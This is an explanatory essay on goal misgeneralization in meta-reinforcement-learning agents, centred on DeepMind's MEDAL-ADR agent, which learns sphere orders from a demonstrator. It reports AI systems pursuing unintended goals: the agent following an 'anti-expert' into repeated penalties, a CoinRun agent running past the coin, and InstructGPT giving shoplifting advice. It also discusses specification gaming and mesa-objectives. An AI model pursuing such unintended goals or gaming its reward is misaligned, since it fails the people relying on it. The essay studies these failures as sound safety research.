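# Goal misgeneralization in agents that learn to learn and agents that learn from demonstrators

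## Agents that learn within an episode, and how a goal can generalise wrongly

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a trained AI system meets conditions that its training did not cover and keeps its skills, but uses them to pursue something its designers did not intend. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) studied an agent that DeepMind had trained to visit coloured spheres in the right order by watching an expert. They paired it with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed the partner and was penalised repeatedly, even though its inputs included its past reward.

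Many trained systems cannot react to a mistake after training because nothing in them changes any more. This agent's failure is odd because it had a memory, and training had pushed it to use that memory to work out the right order afresh in each episode. The fault might lie in what the training rewarded, in what the agent came to pursue while it adapted, or in a wrong conclusion it drew about its surroundings.

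### How a network learns to learn

In reinforcement learning an agent acts in an environment step by step. At step $t$ it observes a state, takes an action and receives a number, the reward $r_t$. The rule that turns observations into actions is the agent's policy, usually a neural network whose behaviour depends on its weights, $\theta$. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end. The training algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the expected total reward of an episode,

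$$\eta(\pi_\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t} r_t\Big],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, at most 1, can make later rewards count for less.

What comes out depends heavily on the range of tasks. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, use mazes to explain this: an agent trained in one maze learns the way through that maze, while an agent trained on mazes from a broad class learns a strategy for exploring new ones. Training an agent across many tasks so that it can adapt to the next one from its own experience is called meta-reinforcement learning, or meta-RL. Two papers of November 2016 set out the recipe that matters for the sphere-visiting agent, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, and Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*. Both use a recurrent network, which carries an internal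 state from one step to the next and so has a memory. Training repeats a cycle:

1. The training program draws a task from the task distribution (a range of tasks with their frequencies) and clears the network's memory.
2. The agent acts. At every step the network receives its own last action and the reward that followed, along with whatever it observes of the environment. Duan and colleagues add a flag that marks the end of an episode.
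3. The memory persists for as long as the task stays the same. In Duan and colleagues' version that is a "trial" of several episodes; in Wang and colleagues' version each episode is a new task.
4. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm changes the weights so as to raise the total reward collected over the whole stay in the task. Then the cycle starts again with a fresh task and an empty memory.

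The outer loop is the slow process that changes the weights. It optimises the outer objective, which is reward averaged over the training tasks plus any auxiliary losses (extra training signals that help the network learn useful features). The inner loop is the fast adaptation to one task. After training, the weights stay fixed and only the inner loop runs. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, calls this split theoretical in the case of RL², since there is only one network. The inner loop in RL² is the change in that network's memory as observations arrive, not a separate learner.

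No one writes a rule for exploration into such an agent. Exploring is worthwhile because the outer loop adds up reward over the agent's whole time in an environment. Duan and colleagues tested this with randomly generated mazes that the agent had to navigate by sight. The agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching a target and lost 0.04 for every time step, and the maze and target stayed the same for several episodes. The best strategy is to search efficiently in the first episode and go straight to the target in the others.

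Reward has two roles in this set-up. During training it drives the changes to the weights and is also an input to the network. After training it is only an input. Wang and colleagues tested how much this input mattered on bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among several slot-machine arms with unknown payout rates. When they removed reward from the network's inputs and left everything else unchanged, performance fell to chance on every bandit task. The inner loop therefore needs reward as an input to learn from it, but receiving that input does not guarantee a sensible response. The outer loop shapes only the responses that affected the score in training, so an agent can observe a penalty at test time and fail to act on it if such penalties never required it to change its behaviour during training.

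Wang and colleagues stress that the learned procedure can differ in arbitrary ways from the training algorithm, including in how fast it learns and how it explores. The learned procedure can also perform well. Duan and colleagues compared theirs with the Gittins index, which gives the best possible strategy for certain bandits but which they had to approximate. With 10 arms and 100 pulls, their agent averaged a total reward of 83.5, against 82.8 for the index and 49.9 for random choice. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, it fell behind the index, at 438.9 against 463.7. When they trained the same network to copy the choices of the Gittins method, it matched the method's performance, so the network could represent the better strategy but the outer loop had failed to find it.

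### Why the ideal learner is a Bayesian

If the outer loop did find the best strategy, there is a clean account of how the agent would behave. Ortega and colleagues begin with coins. For each training sequence the program draws a coin with a random bias, every bias being equally likely, and the network has to predict each toss without knowing which coin it has. After $n_H$ heads and $n_T$ tails the best possible forecast for heads is

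$$\frac{n_H+1}{n_H+n_T+2}.$$

After three heads and no tails, this gives 4/5. Nobody shows the network the formula, but its forecasts end up close to the formula's because any other forecast does worse on average over the coins.

The general argument is short. Write $m$ for the hidden task, $P(m)$ for its frequency in training, $x$ for a sequence of observations and $\pi(x)$ for the probability that the predictor gives to that sequence. Suppose training penalises the predictor by $-\log\pi(x)$, the usual loss for predictions. The average loss over all tasks is then

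$$\sum_m P(m)\sum_x P(x\mid m)\,\big[-\log\pi(x)\big] \;=\; -\sum_x P(x)\log\pi(x),$$

where $P(x)=\sum_m P(m)P(x\mid m)$. The task has dropped out of the right-hand side, because the loss depends on the sequence and never on the task behind it. By a standard result of information theory the minimum lies at $\pi(x)=P(x)$. Taken one step at a time, this solution reads

$$\pi(x_t\mid x_{<t})=\sum_m P(m\mid x_{<t})\,P(x_t\mid m,x_{<t}).$$

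The network's forecast of the next observation is an average of the forecasts for each task in the training range, weighted by how probable that task is given what the network has seen so far. This is Bayesian reasoning with the task distribution as the prior (the probabilities held before any evidence comes in). The network never computes Bayes' rule explicitly. Its memory only has to keep what matters for the forecast, which for coins is the counts of heads and tails.

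The same holds for an agent that seeks reward. Among training runs that begin with the same history, tasks occur in proportion to their probability given that history. A policy with the highest average reward must therefore respond to each history as a Bayesian would, weighing the value of further information against immediate reward. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, using small prediction and bandit tasks with known solutions, and found that the trained networks behaved almost exactly like Bayes-optimal agents.

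For the agent among the spheres, the hidden task is the correct order, and the expert's route reveals it. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), which introduced the agent, reports that it could recall a demonstration within an episode long after the expert had left. Its inner loop therefore learned mainly from watching the expert, whereas the bandit agents learned only from their own rewards.

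Ortega and colleagues say the Bayesian account applies to real agents only if the network can represent the optimal strategy, its memory is large enough, and training reaches the minimum, which they call "a very strong assumption". Training did not reach the minimum for Duan and colleagues' agent on the 50-armed bandit problem.

If a perfect Bayesian's prior gives task $m$ zero probability, so that $P(m)=0$, no evidence can raise it. Wang and colleagues trained some of their agents on two-armed bandits in which one arm always paid out 75% of the time and the other 25%. Suppose an ideally trained agent of this kind faces a bandit on which both arms pay out 25% of the time. It will treat each failure on one arm as evidence that the other is the good one, so it will go back and forth between them and never conclude that both are poor. The agent still pursues reward, and does so well given its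 beliefs, but it cannot give up the false belief that one arm pays out 75% of the time.

Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, draw the matching conclusion for sequence predictors, including language models. If a task calls for behaviour unlike anything in the training mixture, there may be no input that makes an ideal predictor do it well, and doing it well may require changing the weights. An ideal agent will not become cautious in such a situation either. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) describes such agents as ambiguity-neutral, meaning they act in new situations as if they knew the probabilities. Some histories are impossible under every training task. For these, Bayes' rule divides zero by zero, so the result is undefined and the agent's behaviour depends on how its network happens to extrapolate.

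### What counts as goal misgeneralization

Shah and colleagues wrote their definition for any learning system. Training picks a function $f_\theta$ from a family of functions with different parameters $\theta$, using a scoring function $s(f_\theta,\mathcal{D}_{\text{train}})$ that measures performance on the training data. For a reinforcement learning agent, the input to $f_\theta$ can be a whole history of observations. An agent that learns within an episode is therefore still a single function, and the way it adapts is part of what may generalise badly.

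Misgeneralization can occur when two parameter settings, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, both perform well on the training data but differ on the test data. The training score does not distinguish them, so which one training produces depends on the model's inductive biases (its tendency to favour some solutions over others) and on chance, such as the random starting weights. Shah and colleagues mostly consider distribution shift, in which test situations differ from training situations.

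Their smallest example has no neural network. Alice teaches an assistant to book flights by showing it her past bookings. The assistant looks for weights on price, stops and night travel that explain her choices. Her true weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes all three, stops most of all. In both of her past bookings she took the non-stop flight, which left at night. The weights 1, −5 and 2 explain those bookings just as well, but they imply that she prefers higher prices and night flights. An assistant that settles on them will book Alice the worst flight available as soon as it gets a list on which the two sets of weights favour different flights.

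To define goal misgeneralization, Shah and colleagues add two terms to their account of misgeneralization in general. A model is capable of a task in a given setting if tuning it to do the task well there is quick compared with learning the task from scratch. The tuning might be a change of prompt or further training on a little data. A model's behaviour is consistent with a goal if, without further tuning, it can be viewed as performing that goal's task well. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in the test setting, the model has the capabilities it needs for the intended goal, but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one. This definition does not require the network to represent a goal or to want anything.

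For choosing examples they use a more practical set of criteria:

- Misgeneralization: training leads the model to behave well in the training setting, and it then behaves badly in the new setting without any chance to train there.
- Robust capabilities: the model visibly keeps clear capabilities in the new setting.
- Attributable goal: there is some non-trivial task on which the model scores close to the optimum in the new setting.

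Shah and colleagues call their account of capability provisional, and the definition depends heavily on how much tuning still counts as quick. An agent that could find the right order by itself after a little extra training is capable of the intended goal, but one that would have to learn exploration from scratch is not, and its failure would fall outside the definition. The third criterion needs the word "non-trivial" because any behaviour fits some goal after the fact. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, observe that even a bottle cap perfectly achieves the objective of behaving like a bottle cap.

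Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, took the term from Shah and colleagues but defined it only for reinforcement learning. Under their definition, the agent earns little reward in the new environment but behaves more like an agent seeking a different reward than like a mechanism with no aim. The definition does not require the agent to be capable of the intended goal. Their best-known case is CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When they moved the coin, the agent mostly ran past it to the end. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

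Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agents were feedforward networks with no memory, so they could not have learned from a missed coin. The sphere-visiting agent, by contrast, had a memory and could observe its own rewards, but it still failed to correct itself.

### Two failures that look similar

An agent can also fail under new conditions because its skills stop working, which Shah and colleagues call capability misgeneralization. When they turned the same agent's view of the world upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. This failure was less harmful than following the wrong partner. An agent that stands still or moves at random in this environment usually ends with a reward of 0 or 1, whereas the agent that followed the wrong partner ended far below zero, because it could still get around obstacles and so kept incurring penalties.

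In specification gaming, the reward itself is at fault, and the agent scores well by doing something nobody wanted. Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) stress in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* that goal misgeneralization can occur without such a fault. A simple test is to score the bad behaviour with the reward function used in training. A high score points to a fault in the specification. The agent that followed the wrong partner scored very low, and its designers had never rewarded it for following anyone, though they did use an auxiliary loss that trained it to predict where its partner was.

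The test is harder to apply when the reward comes from human judgement. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, a language model fine-tuned on people's preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, which still gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. It may have learned to be informative from harmless questions and then done the same with harmful ones. But the people who rated its answers in training were told to put helpfulness first, so they may have preferred answers like this, in which case the model was doing what it had been rewarded for. Shah and colleagues do not settle which explanation is right.

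A correct reward can fail to determine which goal an agent learns, partly because the outer objective is an average. Situations that are rare in training contribute little to that average, so a policy that handles them badly can still score close to the best. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) shows formally that goal misgeneralization remains possible when training approximately maximises expected reward, but not when it approximately minimises worst-case regret, the largest shortfall from the best achievable reward in any environment. In the paper's grid-world experiments, standard training on randomised environments produced goal misgeneralization. Current regret-based methods resisted it better, though they did not always find the policy that minimises worst-case regret.

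Hubinger and colleagues have a stricter vocabulary for the gap between what training selects for and what the trained system aims at. The base objective is the criterion the training process uses to select among possible models, which in reinforcement learning is generally expected reward. If a learned model runs an optimisation process of its own, the mesa-objective is the criterion it uses to select among its possible outputs. A model has a mesa-objective only if it searches through options and ranks them by an explicitly represented objective, which its behaviour alone cannot establish. Hubinger and colleagues cite the RL² work as evidence that recurrent networks can learn optimisation algorithms, but it is disputed whether the agents in the known cases of goal misgeneralization did so. The weaker term inner objective covers what an agent's adaptation within a task appears to pursue, whether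 or not the network represents any goal.

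## How DeepMind trained an agent to learn from a demonstrator

DeepMind's Cultural General Intelligence Team trained the agent that later followed a wrong partner. The team wanted an agent capable of cultural transmission, meaning one that picks up behaviour by watching another agent and can still reproduce it after that agent has left. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* describes the result, MEDAL-ADR, named after the ingredients of its training: memory, expert, dropout, attention loss and automatic domain randomisation.

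Ordinary imitation learning uses demonstrations to set a network's weights, but once MEDAL-ADR was trained, a new demonstration changed only its memory, in the inner loop.

The team published a revised version, *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2023), in *Nature Communications* in November 2023. It reports the same kind of agent and largely the same experiments, but presents one stage of the agent's training quite differently.

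### A world with a hidden order

The team built a simulated environment called GoalCycle3D. Each task takes place in a square world between 16 and 37 metres on a side, with bumpy ground, obstacles to walk around and others to jump over or crouch under. A program generates the worlds at random, so the agent cannot rely on a memorised route. Players earn reward by visiting several coloured spheres in a particular cyclic order. The program also picks that order at random, so the agent cannot infer it from the spheres' colours or positions.

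The agent perceives all this through a simulated laser scanner with 196 rays. Each ray returns the kind of object it hits, the distance and, for a sphere, the colour. The network also receives the reward from the previous step. An episode lasts 1,800 steps.

The reward rule has three parts:

- A player gets +1 for the first sphere it enters and for every later sphere that comes next in the order.
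- A wrong sphere costs 1 point, and the player must then carry on as if that sphere were its first.
- Re-entering the sphere it has just left earns 0.

Visiting the spheres in reverse order scores exactly as much as visiting them in the correct order, but doubling back partway scores less. A player that alternates between two neighbouring spheres gets +1, +1, −1, +1, −1 and so on, so its total never exceeds 2. In the team's tests of a five-sphere game, a scripted player averaged 1.2 points when it kept to two spheres, 8.3 with three, 12.6 with four and 23.5 with the full circuit.

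How likely is a player to guess a correct order? Because the order is a cycle, the starting sphere does not matter. Fix one of the $n$ spheres as the start, and the other $n-1$ can follow it in $(n-1)!$ different sequences. Two of those earn reward, one for each direction, so the chance of picking a correct order at random is

$$\frac{2}{(n-1)!}.$$

With four spheres this is 2/6, or 1/3, and with five it is 2/24, or 1/12. The team always used at least four spheres, so a guess was more likely to be wrong than right.

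The reward rule also determines whether blind trial and error earns reward on average. A player that picks its next sphere at random from all the others has two correct choices just after a fresh start, since either direction will do. After a correct step, the direction is fixed and only one choice is correct. With four spheres, the average reward per visit is +1/3 in the first situation and −1/3 in the second. The player spends equal time in both, so its overall average reward is zero. With five spheres, the averages are 0 and −1/2, and the player loses about 0.2 points per visit over the long run.

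A player that draws conclusions from its mistakes does much better. If direction is ignored, four spheres allow only three circuits, which differ in which spheres are opposite each other. If the player tries only unvisited spheres, a wrong visit means that the sphere it left and the sphere it entered are opposite each other, which determines the whole circuit. A perfect reasoner therefore incurs at most one penalty in a four-sphere game. Five spheres allow twelve circuits and require more reasoning.

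### The demonstrator, and a score for learning from it

During training, the agent shares its world with an expert bot, a demonstrator scripted to visit spheres in the rewarded order. The bot moves in a simple and slightly wasteful way, passing through the centre of every sphere although touching the edge is enough. The agent gets no reward for staying near the bot or matching its movements, because each player collects reward only for its own visits.

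Imitation can still emerge from such a reward, but the team argues that it could not if the agent observed everything that determines its reward and learned a separate value for every possible state. The bot's behaviour would then add nothing to what the agent already knew, so reinforcement learning would not train the agent to respond to it. In GoalCycle3D the order is hidden, but the bot's route reveals it. An agent that happens to respond to that route gets more reward, so training strengthens the response. How much the route reveals depends on the bot, and the bots in training always knew the order.

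To measure how much an agent gains from a demonstration, the team runs it through three versions of the same task. The expert is present throughout in one, absent throughout in another, and present only for the first half in the last. Write $A_{\text{full}}$, $A_{\text{solo}}$ and $A_{\text{half}}$ for the agent's scores in these versions, and $E$ for the expert's own score. The cultural transmission score, or CT score, is

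$$\mathrm{CT}=\frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\,(A_{\text{full}}+A_{\text{half}})-A_{\text{solo}}}{E}.$$

This is the agent's average score over the two versions with an expert, minus its score alone, as a fraction of the expert's score. Only $A_{\text{half}}$ depends on what the agent does after the expert has gone. Four idealised agents show how the score behaves, with their results given as fractions of the expert's:

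| Agent | $A_{\text{full}}$ | $A_{\text{half}}$ | $A_{\text{solo}}$ | CT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never scores at all | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Works out the order alone, as well as the expert performs it | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Follows perfectly, then is lost without the expert | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Follows perfectly and remembers | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The formula gives the pure follower a score of ½ × (1 + 0.5) − 0 = 0.75. The team wanted an agent with a score near 1.

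A useless agent and an excellent one can both get a CT score of 0, since both ignore the expert. Any skill the agent has on its own also lowers its CT score. An agent that follows and remembers perfectly but could have earned 60% of the expert's score alone gets only 0.4. The team points out that middle scores are ambiguous too, because an agent that follows and remembers imperfectly can get the same score as a perfect follower with no recall. Both get 0.75 if the imperfect agent scores 0.8 with the full demonstration, 0.7 with half of it and 0 alone.

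Both directions around the circuit earned the same reward, which gave the team a separate way to check that information passed from the expert to the agent. The method comes from research on animals, where experimenters show different subjects different solutions to the same problem and see which one each subject uses. An agent that worked out the order for itself would have no reason to prefer the expert's direction. Over 1,000 trials, every full correct circuit that MEDAL-ADR completed went in the direction the expert had shown, which reward alone cannot explain.

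### Memory, expert, dropout and attention loss

Bhoopchand and colleagues tested which components of the training were necessary by removing some and retraining, averaging the results over ten random starts each time. The agents in the tests of memory, the expert, dropout and the attention loss trained on five-sphere games in small worlds with almost no obstacles.

The memory is an LSTM, a standard recurrent network, with 512 units. The team calls its output the agent's "belief", and the agent uses it to choose actions. When the team replaced the LSTM with a similarly sized network without recurrent connections, the agent scored 0. Such a network responds only to its current input, so it cannot keep track of which spheres the bot has visited.

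Removing the expert also gave a score of 0. This test removed dropout and the attention loss too, which have no use without an expert, and left an ordinary reinforcement learning agent with a memory. The agent learned to avoid the spheres. This is unsurprising, because in the five-sphere game an agent that has not yet learned to reason about the order loses points on average by touching spheres at random. Training therefore pushes it to stop touching them before it can discover anything better.

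In expert dropout, the bot disappears from the agent's view for parts of an episode. At each step, the bot switches between visible and hidden with a small probability $p$. The main experiment started with $p = 20/1800$, which gives about 20 switches per episode. While the bot is hidden, the agent can keep scoring only if it remembers the order, so dropout rewards the agent for remembering the demonstration.

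An agent trained without dropout, in a set-up close to that of earlier social-learning agents, scored higher early in training because the bot was always there to follow, but it ended with a lower CT score. The team then compared its recall with MEDAL-ADR's by letting each agent accompany an expert for 900 steps and then continue alone for several more stretches of 900 steps. The agent trained without dropout could not continue once the expert had gone. MEDAL-ADR maintained a good score for several stretches, well past the 1,800 steps of its training episodes.

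The attention loss is an auxiliary loss: from its belief and its current action, the network must predict the demonstrator's position relative to itself. If $p_t$ is the true relative position and $\hat p_t$ the prediction, the quantity that training minimises is, in outline,

$$L = L_{\text{RL}} + 10\,\lVert \hat p_t - p_t \rVert_1,$$

where $L_{\text{RL}}$ is the loss of the reinforcement learning algorithm and the second term is the sum of the absolute errors along the three axes. It drops to zero whenever the expert is hidden. The true position comes from a sensor that the network never receives as an input, so the agent does not need that sensor after training. The team chose the weight of 10 because agents with a higher weight used the expert better. Predicting the demonstrator's present position also worked better than predicting a past or future one.

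Without this loss the agent again scored 0. It ignored the bot and tried to learn alone, although the bot was in the world and knew the order. The team also trained a simple classifier to tell from an agent's memory whether the expert was present. The classifier was accurate for agents trained with the attention loss, and a few "social neurons" carried most of the information. It did poorly for the agent trained without the loss, where no such neurons stood out.

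The attention loss rewards the network for representing the demonstrator's position, so an agent could satisfy it while walking in the opposite direction. But the loss also makes the demonstrator's movements easy for the rest of the network to use, and none of the agents trained without it learned to follow. Whether such a signal is part of the specification of the agent's goal is a general question about outer objectives.

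### Four phases of training

Automatic domain randomisation, the last ingredient, widens the range of training tasks as the agent improves. The team first trained an agent without it, on a single kind of task: four spheres in a small, flat world with no obstacles. The positions of the spheres and the rewarded order still changed from episode to episode. Training went through four phases, which *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* identifies from the CT score, the agent's own score and videos:

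1. Exploring: the agent learns to move about and perceive its surroundings, with little gain in score.
2. Following: it learns to go where the bot goes, and the CT score climbs to 0.75, the value for a pure follower.
3. Remembering: it carries on with the order after the bot disappears. The CT score approaches 1 and the agent's own score keeps rising.
4. Experimenting: it works out the order by itself. The CT score falls back towards 0 while its own score rises further.

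Only the last phase bears on goal misgeneralization. The agent now tests hypotheses about the order and settles on one that earns reward, whether or not the bot is present. It outscores the bot because it has learned that touching a sphere is enough. We can recognize this success only from the rising reward, because an agent that had forgotten everything would also have a CT score of 0.

So the team's set-up, with the same reward rule and a network that receives its last reward, can produce an agent that finds the order from its own successes and penalties. But the four-phase curve comes from one representative run, in a game where a perfect reasoner needs at most one penalty to find the circuit. It doesn't show that the same training would reach the fourth phase with five spheres or in a large world full of obstacles.

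Bhoopchand and colleagues also conclude that experimenting depends on having learned from others first, citing the agent trained without an expert, which never scored. But that agent trained with five spheres, where random visits lose points on average, while the agent that learned to experiment trained with four, where they break even. An agent trained alone on the four-sphere game would be a fairer comparison. The evidence does show that following and remembering came before experimenting in this run, and that ordinary reinforcement learning failed without an expert on the five-sphere game.

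### A curriculum that kept the demonstrator useful

MEDAL-ADR's training program varies seven settings: the size of the world, the density of each of the two kinds of obstacle, two measures of how bumpy the ground is, the speed of the bot, and the probability that it appears or disappears. For each task, the program draws every setting from a range. It starts with narrow ranges and adjusts them according to how well the agent learns from the expert.

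The adjustment works one boundary at a time. The program fixes a setting at the edge of its current range, for instance the largest world allowed so far, and draws the other settings as usual. It then runs the three episodes needed for a CT score, with the expert present, absent and present for half the time. If $\phi$ is the upper limit of a setting, $\Delta$ a fixed step and $\bar c$ the average CT score measured at that limit, the update is

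$$\phi \leftarrow \begin{cases}\phi+\Delta & \text{if } \bar c>0.85,\\ \phi-\Delta & \text{if } \bar c<0.75,\\ \phi & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Lower limits move in the opposite direction, and some stay fixed. The program draws new tasks every ten minutes, which allows 30 to 50 episodes on each. The lower threshold equals the value for an agent that follows perfectly but remembers nothing, and the upper threshold is higher. Such an agent therefore cannot widen the range until it begins to recall what it has seen.

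The team chose the CT score over the agent's reward because the best possible reward falls as worlds grow larger, which would make any fixed threshold unreliable. The choice also meant that an agent that found the order by itself was treated as a failure, whereas a curriculum based on reward would have treated it as a success and given it harder tasks.

An experiment that varied a single setting shows the effect most clearly. The team started with a small world like the one in the four-phase run and increased only its size, from 16 metres up to 37, whenever the CT score passed 0.8. The agent went through the exploring, following and remembering phases as before. The CT score then rose to nearly 1 and stayed above 0.7 for the rest of training, and the agent never entered the fourth phase. The team attributes this to new tasks arriving before the agent could become independent on the old ones.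 Larger worlds probably also make experimenting slower, because the agent must walk further to test each guess, though the team did not measure that separately.

The team avoided the fourth phase intentionally. In an appendix to the 2022 version, it writes that this means controlling the difficulty of the tasks so that learning from the expert always works better than acting independently. The expert must always know something that the agent cannot easily find out. The team explains why it avoided such interesting behaviour: "The reason is quite simply expediency". It wanted a strong, general ability to learn from others, and it left experimenting for future work, as something that further training could add.

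The curriculum used the CT score only to choose tasks. The score never entered the loss, so no update to the weights directly rewarded dependence on the expert. The curriculum also had no way to make an independent agent dependent again. If an agent learned to solve the hardest current tasks alone, its CT score would fall below 0.75 and the program would narrow the range, giving it easier worlds in which independence should be no harder. The method therefore depends on moving the agent to harder tasks before it learns to solve the current ones alone.

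The team also used the CT score to choose which snapshot of the trained agent to analyse. It required an average CT score of at least 0.80 and reasonably wide ranges for the settings. A snapshot that had learned to manage without the expert would have failed this requirement. Both the training tasks and the 
selection of MEDAL-ADR favoured reliance on the demonstrator. The agent also trained on five spheres, where a random guess succeeds one time in twelve. The curriculum may therefore not be the only reason it did not learn to experiment.

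The curriculum held off the fourth phase and also helped the agent learn. Training ran for over 300 hours at about four million steps an hour, and the agent spent roughly the first 100 hours in small, simple worlds before the ranges began to widen. An agent that started at the highest difficulty barely learned. Another, trained on the full mixture of easy and hard tasks from the start, reached only about half of MEDAL-ADR's CT score. On test tasks where the expert was a recording of a human player, MEDAL-ADR ended at 0.85 in empty four-sphere worlds and lower with five spheres.

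The 2023 article, *Learning Few-Shot Imitation as Cultural Transmission*, presents the fourth phase differently. Bhoopchand and colleagues call cultural transmission a "bridge" to adaptation. In their account, the agent first learns to imitate, and further reinforcement learning then leads it to experiment and surpass its demonstrator. They introduce the curriculum as a solution to a different problem, how to teach imitation in more complex worlds, and describe it as a way of maintaining imitation. The article and its supplement omit the earlier passage about deliberately avoiding the fourth phase, although the supplement still reports that an agent trained with a growing world no longer reaches it.

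The size of the world in the four-phase run also changed, from 16 metres on a side in the 2022 version to 20 metres in the 2023 article, but the supplement still compares the run with one that began at 16 metres. The reward rule, the CT formula, the seven settings and the thresholds of 0.75 and 0.85 are the same in both versions.

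## What the agent did when the demonstrator was wrong

Every bot that MEDAL-ADR met in training knew the correct order. After training, with the weights fixed, the team also tested the agent with bots that followed a wrong order. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* presents the results as graphs of four individual episodes. Each graph traces the agent's position over 1,800 steps, with a cross wherever it entered a wrong sphere.

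- With no bot in the world, the agent could not do the task.
- When a bot showed the correct order for 900 steps and then left, the agent carried on correctly alone.
- When a bot showed the correct order for 900 steps and then switched to a wrong one, the agent followed it through both halves.
- When a bot showed a wrong order for 900 steps and then left, the agent followed it and afterwards kept to the wrong order alone.

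When the bot switched to a wrong order halfway through the episode, the agent had already spent 900 steps on the correct order and earned reward from it. The agent could remember such an order, since it did so in the episode where the bot left at the same point. It therefore probably still remembered the rewarded route when it followed the bot into the wrong spheres.

In the episode where a misleading bot left, the agent had nobody to follow in the second half, so its errors there came from memory. The team did not establish what the agent remembers in such cases, which might be a path across the ground or the sequence of the spheres. The team suggests testing this by moving the spheres when the bot disappears and leaving the sequence unchanged.

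Four episodes show that the agent can behave like this, but not how often it does. Bhoopchand and colleagues include an episode with a wrong demonstration in the main text of their 2023 article, again as a single run, but leave out the bot that switches halfway.

### Clumsy demonstrators, and two routes that both pay

The team's broader tests used demonstrators that were clumsy or that chose between two correct routes. In one test, the team added noise to the bot's movements, and the agent had never encountered such noise in training. The bot was present for 900 steps and absent for the next 900. The team divided the agent's score for the whole episode by what a noise-free bot earned in 900 steps. An agent that follows perfectly but remembers nothing gets 1, and one that also remembers perfectly gets 2.

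With up to 30% noise, MEDAL-ADR could still pick out the correct order and repeat it after the bot had gone. With 50% noise, it still succeeded by following the bot while it was there. Above 50%, the bot's behaviour broke down, so there was no usable demonstration. The team does not report how many episodes it ran at each noise level.

A clumsy guide can still be worth following after it has made a mistake. Suppose a share $e$ of the visits on its route are wrong. A follower then earns, on average,

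$$(1-e)\cdot(+1)+e\cdot(-1)=1-2e$$

per visit, which is positive as long as the guide is right more than half the time. (The noise percentage is not the same thing as $e$, because a bot can wobble on its way to the right sphere.) An agent that abandoned its guide at the first penalty would do worse with a guide of this kind. Sticking with the bot after a penalty therefore looks like robustness when the bot is clumsy, and it is ruinous when the bot is consistently wrong.

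The team took the design of the two-option test from Dawson and Foss, who used it in 1965 to study imitation in budgerigars. MEDAL-ADR matched the expert's direction in every correct circuit over 1,000 trials. The agent is very unlikely to have had a fixed preference for one direction, because the program chose the expert's direction at random throughout training.

This is strong evidence that the agent took its information from the bot, but it does not show what the agent used the information for. Because both directions earn the same reward, an agent that copies whatever the bot does and an agent that treats the bot as a clue to where the reward is would both match the bot every time. The test also counted only correct circuits, so it could not detect any tendency to copy wrong ones. Copying and reward conflict only when the demonstrator follows a route that loses points.

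### The anti-expert

Shah and colleagues ran that test on a larger scale. They paired the trained MEDAL-ADR agent with three scripted bots: an expert, a random bot, and an "anti-expert" that always went to an incorrect next sphere. They removed the dropout, so the partner stayed visible for the whole episode. The worlds were 32 metres on a side, with obstacles and five spheres. They ran each pairing with 100 random seeds and calculated 95% confidence intervals for the average scores by bootstrapping, or resampling the results to see how much the average might vary.

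The agent kept following its partner. With the anti-expert, it performed "far worse than a random policy", even though it received the penalties as input at every step. It still got around the obstacles and reached the same spheres as its partner.

The anti-expert's route caused the agent's low scores. The test worlds were also larger than any in the agent's training, which had not expanded to 32 metres, and the partner never dropped out. But both changes also applied with an expert partner, and Shah and colleagues report on the project's video page that the agent then did about as well as the expert. The page's MEDAL-ADR videos are a fair sample, because Shah and colleagues picked them at random. They label the main clips of their CoinRun agents as cherry-picked.

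The random bot was a milder test than the anti-expert. Shah and colleagues do not specify whether it chose spheres at random or just moved at random. If it chose spheres at random, an agent following it would lose about 0.2 points per visit in a long five-sphere game, while an agent following the anti-expert loses a full point on every visit after the first.

### What ten visits cost

If the five spheres are numbered in the rewarded order, the correct circuit is 1-2-3-4-5 and then back to 1. From any sphere, the two that are not its neighbours in this circuit are wrong to visit next. The only full circuit that is wrong at every step is 1-3-5-2-4, taken in either direction. If the correct circuit is drawn as a pentagon, this one is the star inside it.

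An agent that follows a bot around the star gets +1 for sphere 1, because the first sphere always counts as correct. It then gets −1 for every later visit. After ten visits its total is

$$1+9\times(-1)=-8,$$

while an agent that follows an expert has +10. Real episodes leave time for more than ten visits. The scripted player that averaged 23.5 points on a full five-sphere circuit did so in a flat world of the same size as Shah and colleagues' worlds, so a follower of the anti-expert could end well below −8.

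Almost anything else the agent could do would score better than following the anti-expert. After a penalty, the sphere the agent has just entered counts as a fresh start, so two of the other four spheres are correct. A random guess at that point is right half the time and breaks even on average, while the anti-expert's next step is always wrong. An agent that picked every sphere at random would average about −0.6 over ten visits, and one that stopped moving after its first penalty would finish on 0.

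Shah and colleagues would have wanted the agent to follow the anti-expert to the first two spheres, observe the penalty at the second, and then explore to find the correct order. In the numbered example, the penalty at sphere 3 means that spheres 1 and 3 are not neighbours. Both neighbours of sphere 3 must therefore be among spheres 2, 4 and 5, so a guess among those has a two-in-three chance of being right.

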